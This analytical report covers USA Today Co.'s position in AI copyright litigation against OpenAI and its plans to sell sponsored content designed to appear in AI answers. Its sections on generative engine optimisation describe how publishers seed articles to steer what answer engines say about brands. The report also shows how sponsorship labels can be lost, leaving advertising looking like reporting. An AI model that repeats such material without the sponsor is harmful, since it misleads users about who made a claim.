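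OpenAI defends retrieval separately, arguing that its web-browsing feature only extracts facts from pages, and that publishers who had not yet blocked its bots in robots.txt had given implied permission to copy them. Its bot's name had been public since March 2023, but The New York Times did not impose a hard block until April 2024, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026).

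USA Today Co. now blocks nearly all AI bots that identify themselves, which should make it hard to argue that it has permitted recent copying. But blocking bots may not keep its text out of ChatGPT. OpenAI says that for more than 96% of the alleged copies made through browsing, ChatGPT used only short extracts from Microsoft's Bing search engine and never contacted the publisher's site. A newspaper that wants to appear in Bing has to allow Microsoft's crawler, so its control over those extracts depends on its arrangements with Microsoft and on Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

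Stein has already decided some points that affect the new suit. In *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025, according to Sookman, he ruled that ignoring robots.txt does not break the DMCA's ban on getting around technical protections. This gives publishers another reason to enforce their blocks at the network level. In the same decision, he allowed claims to proceed over infringing answers and the deliberate removal of copyright information.

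OpenAI argues that its extraction software strips out a page's code to obtain usable text, and that any loss of copyright information is a side effect. This is plausible, since extractors routinely lose such details. If USA Today Co. put the author and copyright notice in the text of each Markdown copy, an AI company that removed them would find it harder to make that argument, though this would not help with articles OpenAI copied years ago.

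The publishers filed their opposition to the motions in October, as Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reported. Final replies were due by 6 November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). USA Today Co. sued in the same district, so Stein's decision will probably shape its case even if another judge hears it. Stein may rule on training before retrieval. In the September motions, the publishers pressed their claims over retrieval and answers against Microsoft alone, because a dispute over sanctions was holding up the same claims against OpenAI.

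### How licences affect fair use

Both sides' motions mainly concern *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission. American courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Courts look more favourably on *transformative* uses, which serve a new purpose. OpenAI argues that training is highly transformative, that news is mostly factual, and that training has done no harm the law recognises.

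The licences with Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity bear on the fourth fair-use factor. Suppose Meta pays for a local paper's archive and OpenAI copies the same archive without paying. Even if the paper has lost no readers, it can argue that it has lost the fee OpenAI would otherwise have paid. Each deal publishers sign makes it easier to show that AI developers do pay such fees. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) describes a filing in which The New York Times and its fellow plaintiffs argue that licences already exist and cost little compared with what AI developers spend.

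The standard objection is that this argument is circular. OpenAI owes a fee only if its copying was unlawful, but the court is considering the fee to decide whether it was. Any copyright owner could say it would have liked to be paid, so if a lost fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case.

Two decisions that bind Stein, both from the federal appeals court for New York, limit the argument. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the oil company's researchers had photocopied journal articles. The court counted the lost fees because publishers already had a practical way to license such copies, but said only traditional, reasonable or likely markets should count. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher had printed small images of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. The court held that the use was transformative,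 and that the owner could not claim lost fees for a transformative use merely because it was willing to sell licences.

The importance of USA Today Co.'s licences may therefore depend on how the court sees the purpose of the copying. If the court finds training transformative, OpenAI can cite *Bill Graham* as a strong answer to any claim for lost training fees. Otherwise, *Texaco* favours the publishers, since AI companies have been buying news for several years. Even then, the publishers may struggle because OpenAI built WebText in 2019, before there was much of a market for AI licences. They would have to show that such a market was already likely to develop.

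The two best-known rulings on training large language models both rejected the claim for lost licensing fees. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, held that copyright does not entitle authors to a market for licensing their books as training material. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the claim for such fees as circular. Both judges sit in California, so Stein does not have to follow them. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware had ruled the other way, counting the potential market for AI training data against a company that had copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a research tool. That tool did not generate text, and it competed directly with Thomson Reuters.

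Federal agencies are also divided, though their opinions don't bind the court. In May 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that lost licence fees can count against fair use where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. The Justice Department sided with OpenAI in September 2026, warning in a statement to the court that restricting language models based on a mistaken view of fair use would hold back science and creative work (United States, 2026). The news publishers replied that the department had filed before seeing the evidence and had ignored the Copyright Office's report.

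Publishers can avoid the circularity objection by proving other kinds of harm, such as lost readers. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his analysis but produced no measurements of their own. The publishers reply that OpenAI has to prove the absence of harm, and they cite Microsoft's internal records, which show fewer clicks to their sites from Copilot than from ordinary Bing searches.

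USA Today Co. may find it especially difficult to prove that it lost readers because of OpenAI. Throughout 2026, its executives have blamed its falling audience and advertising largely on changes at Google, and OpenAI can quote them to argue that ChatGPT was not the cause.

Another kind of harm is *market dilution*, in which AI-written articles flood the market and compete with the originals without copying their wording. Chhabria thought this could be a strong argument and that news might be particularly vulnerable, but the plaintiffs in his case had offered too little evidence. To supply that evidence, the news publishers calculate that generating one million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800. They also describe a four-person company that runs 200 AI-written sites posing as local newsrooms and hobby publications. USA Today Co., which publishes more than 200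 local papers, could make the same argument with some force, but it would still have to connect the imitators to OpenAI and to its own losses.

### What a ruling could do to licence prices

Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) describes a win for OpenAI and Microsoft as a potential "massive blow" to publishers' ability to charge for their work. PPC Land expects publishers to lose all their bargaining power if a court rules that both training and retrieval are fair use.

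Meta's behaviour is some evidence against that, because it agreed to pay USA Today Co. about six months after winning its fair-use case in June 2025. That ruling concerned training on books, whereas Meta wanted, at least partly, current news for its assistant. An AI company that is legally allowed to copy an article still has to obtain it, and a contract can provide prompt, reliable access to pages that the publisher blocks or keeps behind a paywall.

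A broad win for OpenAI would probably reduce the value of the archive more than that of fresh local reporting. Old articles are already in many collections, and AI companies would have little reason to pay to train on them again. The price of fresh reporting would depend more on whether USA Today Co. could keep unlicensed bots out. A ruling against OpenAI on training would raise the value of the archive that Reed is having digitised, and could bring damages for past copying.

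The outcome on retrieval is harder to predict. An answer about last night's council meeting serves much the same purpose as the newspaper's report, so it is less obviously transformative than training. But OpenAI notes that Stein has already held that two texts are not similar enough for infringement if they share only facts. ChatGPT's answer could therefore say that the council had postponed a vote until 14 January without infringing the newspaper's copyright, even if the court found that copying the page to produce the answer was unlawful.

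## Making sponsored content visible to AI systems

USA Today Co. also hopes advertisers will pay to appear in AI answers. In August 2026, Kara Chiles told Digiday that the company was working "within this quarter" on making branded and sponsored content visible to language models. Advertisers pay for such articles, and publishers label them as advertising. Chiles declined to describe the method or say which advertisers the company was approaching.

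That quarter ended in September. The company mentioned such content again in its November results, so it has probably begun pitching the idea. It is unclear whether advertisers can buy the content as a separate product yet.

### From sponsored article to AI answer

The German advertising seller BCN, a joint venture of the publishers Hubert Burda Media, Funke and Klambt, has described a service of this kind. Digiday's *How a German publisher JV is turning LLM visibility into a premium brand buy* explains the steps, which a local American paper could follow for an advertiser such as Hale Roofing, an invented example.

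The paper's commercial staff would write questions that a homeowner might ask, such as "How long does a metal roof last?" They would put these to several answer engines and record which roofers and websites the answers named or cited. They would then write a sponsored article that answered the same questions. BCN favours lists, reviews and comparisons, and now designs some of this content mainly for AI systems rather than human readers. With *GEO Brand Impact*, BCN offers to keep the articles online for up to 12 months. The paper would then repeat the questions and look for changes in how often and how favourably the answers mentioned Hale.

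The paper would also have to let AI bots fetch the article. USA Today Co. blocks most of them, so it would have to either open its sponsored pages to more bots or limit the service to Google and its own licensees.

Hale could publish the same article on its own website for much less, but it would pay the newspaper in the hope that answer engines trust a news site more. Noah Greenberg, whose company Stacker distributes sponsored content to thousands of publishers, told Axios for *GEO drives new brand-media deals* (2026) that more mentions on other people's websites make a brand more visible to AI. His company would benefit if that were true, but some independent research supports it. In controlled experiments, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) placed content on platforms that answer engines often cite, and some of it appeared in the engines' citations and answers. *GEOHunter*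 (2026) notes that paid promoters no longer need to build a website and raise its ranking, because they can publish on platforms the engines already trust.

Sponsored articles nevertheless make up a very small share of the sources that answer engines cite. Muck Rack's *Generative Pulse* (2026) analysed more than 25 million links from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and classed 0.3% as paid or advertorial content, compared with 27% as journalism. Corporate blogs and other company content made up 24%, according to PR Daily's *The Scoop*, so a brand's own website may be a better investment than it seems. Muck Rack sells software to the public relations industry, which benefits if unpaid coverage works better than advertising. The 0.3% also doesn't show how well a typical sponsored article performs, because such articles may be an equally small share of the pages available to cite.

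### What rival publishers sell

Several publishers already sell advertisers visibility in AI answers or are testing it with them. Digiday reports that Bustle Digital Group has teamed up with Profound, which makes tools for tracking brands in AI answers, to help brands such as Pampers and Innisfree appear in AI recommendations. Axios, Forbes and The Washington Post are also developing such products, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing* on AI visibility.

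The results that publishers have made public come from their own measurements.

| Publisher | What it offers brands | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Mail | Sponsored articles matched to questions it tracks | One finance brand's visibility rose from about 50% to nearly 75% |
| Future | Its tracking tool, Future Optic, as part of branded content packages | AI citations from Future's sources grew 28% in a three-month Samsung campaign |
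| Time | Branded articles and videos, and advertisements in its Markdown pages | None; its partner Mobian said it was too early to know |

The Daily Mail's result is the most relevant. Davies (2026) reports in *The Daily Mail tests GEO with brands ahead of AI visibility product* that the newspaper is running 12 to 15 tests in the United States, Britain and Australia, and plans an official product for early 2027. Carly Steven, its director of search optimisation, said the team tracked answers over a long period before setting a baseline, which makes a chance result less likely. She also said that AI platforms cited the sponsored content for most of the questions tracked, so it probably contributed to the increase.

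But this was one test of a dozen or more, and the newspaper chose which result to announce. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the article's effect from the brand's other marketing or changes in the answer engines. The Daily Mail could address this by tracking similar questions on which it had published nothing. Steven acknowledged that the method can have less effect on subjects where government or medical sites supply most of the citations.

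Digiday describes Future's 28% figure as growth in citations from Future's own sources, so it does not establish that more answers mentioned Samsung or recommended its products.

Time sells two products. In the first, its partner Mobian compares a brand's advertising with what ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity say about the brand in response to up to 100 prompts. Time then makes articles and videos to close the gap, as Digiday's *Time pitches GEO insights into a new brand offering* describes. The second is "agent ads", the sponsored blocks in Time's Markdown pages. Mobian writes these as questions and answers based on the brand's brief, and the client approves them. Mobian then puts the same questions to AI search engines and scores the brand's visibility, favourability and accuracy, Digiday reports. Mobian is therefore scoring its own work, using questions it chose. An outside firm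 using questions from real customers would provide better evidence.

Agent ads also have a limited reach. Time serves Google's crawlers the same pages it serves human readers, so the ads in its Markdown copies can't enter AI Overviews through those crawlers.

Even a brand that appears in more AI answers may struggle to show that this led to sales, because few people click the links. BCN therefore sells its service as brand awareness, at the premium end of its branded content prices. Search Engine Journal argues that people discover a brand in an AI answer and search for it by name later, which click counts would miss. That is plausible, but an advertiser would need to compare its sales or searches for its name with and without a campaign to test it.

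Advertising buyers disagree about whether to try agent ads. In Digiday's *Clients are hungry for AI visibility aids, but buyers are skeptical*, Sam Huston of the agency Dept said he would test them, while Stephan Kopp of Mediaplus Performance said they would not influence language models. A study by the agency Charlie Oscar estimated that 63% of a brand's visibility came from its long-term reputation and 26% from current marketing. Huston expected the money for agent ads to come from programmatic display budgets. If so, some of USA Today Co.'s new income could replace income from advertising it already sells.

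### How an answer can lose the advertising label

Suppose the Hale article is labeled "Paid for by Hale Roofing" at the top and, several paragraphs down, includes the firm's claim that it offers the best roof warranty in the county. A homeowner asks an answer engine which local roofer to hire. The engine replies that Hale has the county's best warranty, credits the newspaper and links to the article, so the homeowner mistakes the advertiser's claim for a reporter's finding.

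Software may have dropped the label when it extracted the text or cut it into chunks, or the model may have received the label and left it out of the answer. An ordinary citation check would miss the omission because the linked page does contain the claim. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) therefore proposes judging the question, the source and the answer's use of that source together. Hale's article is a reasonable source for the length of Hale's warranty, provided the answer makes clear who supplied the information, but a poor source for a comparison with competitors.

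Agent ads can make this confusion more likely. Lane found that Time's ad for Ally Bank contained tables of facts with a "Source" column and questions such as "What online banks have no ATM fees?" The answers named Ally first and were vague about competitors. Without its label, a passage from the ad could easily look like reference material from Time.

No published study appears to have measured how often answer engines drop a sponsorship label. *When Bots Browse* comes fairly close, testing how 12 AI agents handled product references and links placed in three live articles, in 15 formats ranging from hidden code to visible text. A similar experiment could label the same sponsored article at the top, in its metadata or in every paragraph, then count how many answers disclosed the sponsor.

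*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) provides more evidence that commercial influence in a conversation works. It describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, who chose randomly sponsored e-books much more often when a conversation actively promoted them than when the books had a traditional search placement. But the groups did not differ significantly when offered a choice between keeping the book and taking a dollar, so the experiments did not show that persuasion left people with books they valued less. A stray sentence about Hale would probably persuade fewer people than an active sales pitch, but people would have less reason to suspect it.

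### Disclosure rules

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) prohibits deceptive advertising. In its 2015 guide to native advertising, meaning ads that resemble the articles around them, the FTC says that disclosures should remain when others republish an ad, and that everyone who helps create or present the ad is responsible for avoiding deception. The guide predates answer engines, so its application to them is uncertain. A newspaper that labels its page can fairly argue that it doesn't control what an AI company does with the text. That argument is weaker if the newspaper has sold the advertiser a place in AI answers, because it then intends the text to appear without the rest of the page.

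The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill from the office of Representative Seth Magaziner, would require AI answers to carry a clear disclosure, visible without scrolling, when they use a retrieval source that a third party has "provided or funded" under a commercial arrangement. That could cover the Hale article. Read literally, it could also cover ordinary news that Meta or Microsoft has licensed, since a publisher provides those articles under a contract. The bill's effect on USA Today Co. would depend heavily on what counts as a commercial arrangement.

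Google's site reputation abuse policy, introduced in 2024, targets third-party content that a website publishes to exploit its standing in search. It exempts advertorials meant for a publication's regular readers, but a sponsored article written mainly for AI systems fits that exemption poorly. AI Overviews relies on Google's ordinary ranking systems, so a page that Google demotes for spam would probably be less likely to appear there too. USA Today Co. has reason to be careful because a Google spam policy has already reduced its revenue from outside vendors.

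AI companies generally label the advertisements they sell in their own products and keep them separate from the answer, but they don't do the same for sponsored articles that their systems use as sources. According to Lane, no model developer has said that its software recognises the code marking the start and end of Time's agent ads. Rob Derow of BCG X, Boston Consulting Group's technology unit, told Digiday that developers might eventually treat such ads as cloaking and penalise the pages that carry them.

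### The publishers' case

Publishers argue that they are responding to demand. Brands are already asking the Daily Mail and Time how to appear in AI answers, and if newspapers refuse to help, those brands can go elsewhere, including to GEO vendors. Publishers told Digiday that many of these vendors promise top citations without a credible method. A newspaper can at least check an advertiser's claims and put its name on the page.

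AI answers about companies can also be wrong, and a sponsored article may correct them. Digiday reports that Mobian analysed 750 brands and found that 17% of citations were either factually inaccurate or inconsistent with how the brand presented itself. But the second category can include accurate criticism. If an AI answer includes a warning that Hale often finishes jobs late, and customers' records support it, advertising should not be able to remove the warning.

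The publishers' strongest argument is that they can write labels for machines as well as people. Time already puts a "sponsored content" notice at the top of each agent ad, and says no policy requires it to. Naming the sponsor in each claim would be safer, as in "Hale Roofing, which paid for this article, says its warranty lasts 30 years." Software that extracts text or splits it into chunks would then be much less likely to separate the claim from its source. The model could still leave out the sponsor when it wrote the answer, so the publisher would need to test real answers as well as its own pages.

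An advertiser may resist such a prominent label, especially if it makes models less likely to use the claim. The publisher should offer the service only if the advertiser accepts that risk. Rita Steinberg of the agency FUSE Create told Digiday that publishers could improve the conditions for visibility but could not credibly guarantee a place in an answer.

### Effects on the news archive

A company that licenses news is paying partly for a source it can trust. If sponsored articles arrive in the same feed without reliable labels, the licensee has to find and remove them or risk repeating advertising as news. Removing them is easy if every article has an accurate sponsorship field, but it could be harder in an older archive, where some records may lack one.

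Licensees may object to receiving sponsored content even when the labels work. Microsoft and Meta sell advertising, so they have little reason to let a newspaper's advertisers appear in their answers for free. They could require USA Today Co. to exclude sponsored content from its licensed feed, which would protect the value of the news but keep the advertisers out of those answers.

As an illustration, if the company sold 50 campaigns a year at $50,000 each, it would earn $2.5 million before costs. Its AI licences may bring in about $17 million a year, judging by the third-quarter increase in digital other revenue, so a 15% cut in licence fees would cancel out the income from the campaigns. A cut that large seems unlikely if sponsored articles are few and easy to filter out, but more plausible if a licensee finds that it has been presenting advertisements as USA Today's reporting.

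If USA Today Co. opened only its sponsored pages to unlicensed bots, the bots' owners would receive its advertising but none of its news, and could reasonably conclude that its sites were a poor source. The company could protect its news sites' reputation by putting sponsored articles on a separate domain, but advertisers would then lose much of the association with a trusted newspaper that they were paying for.
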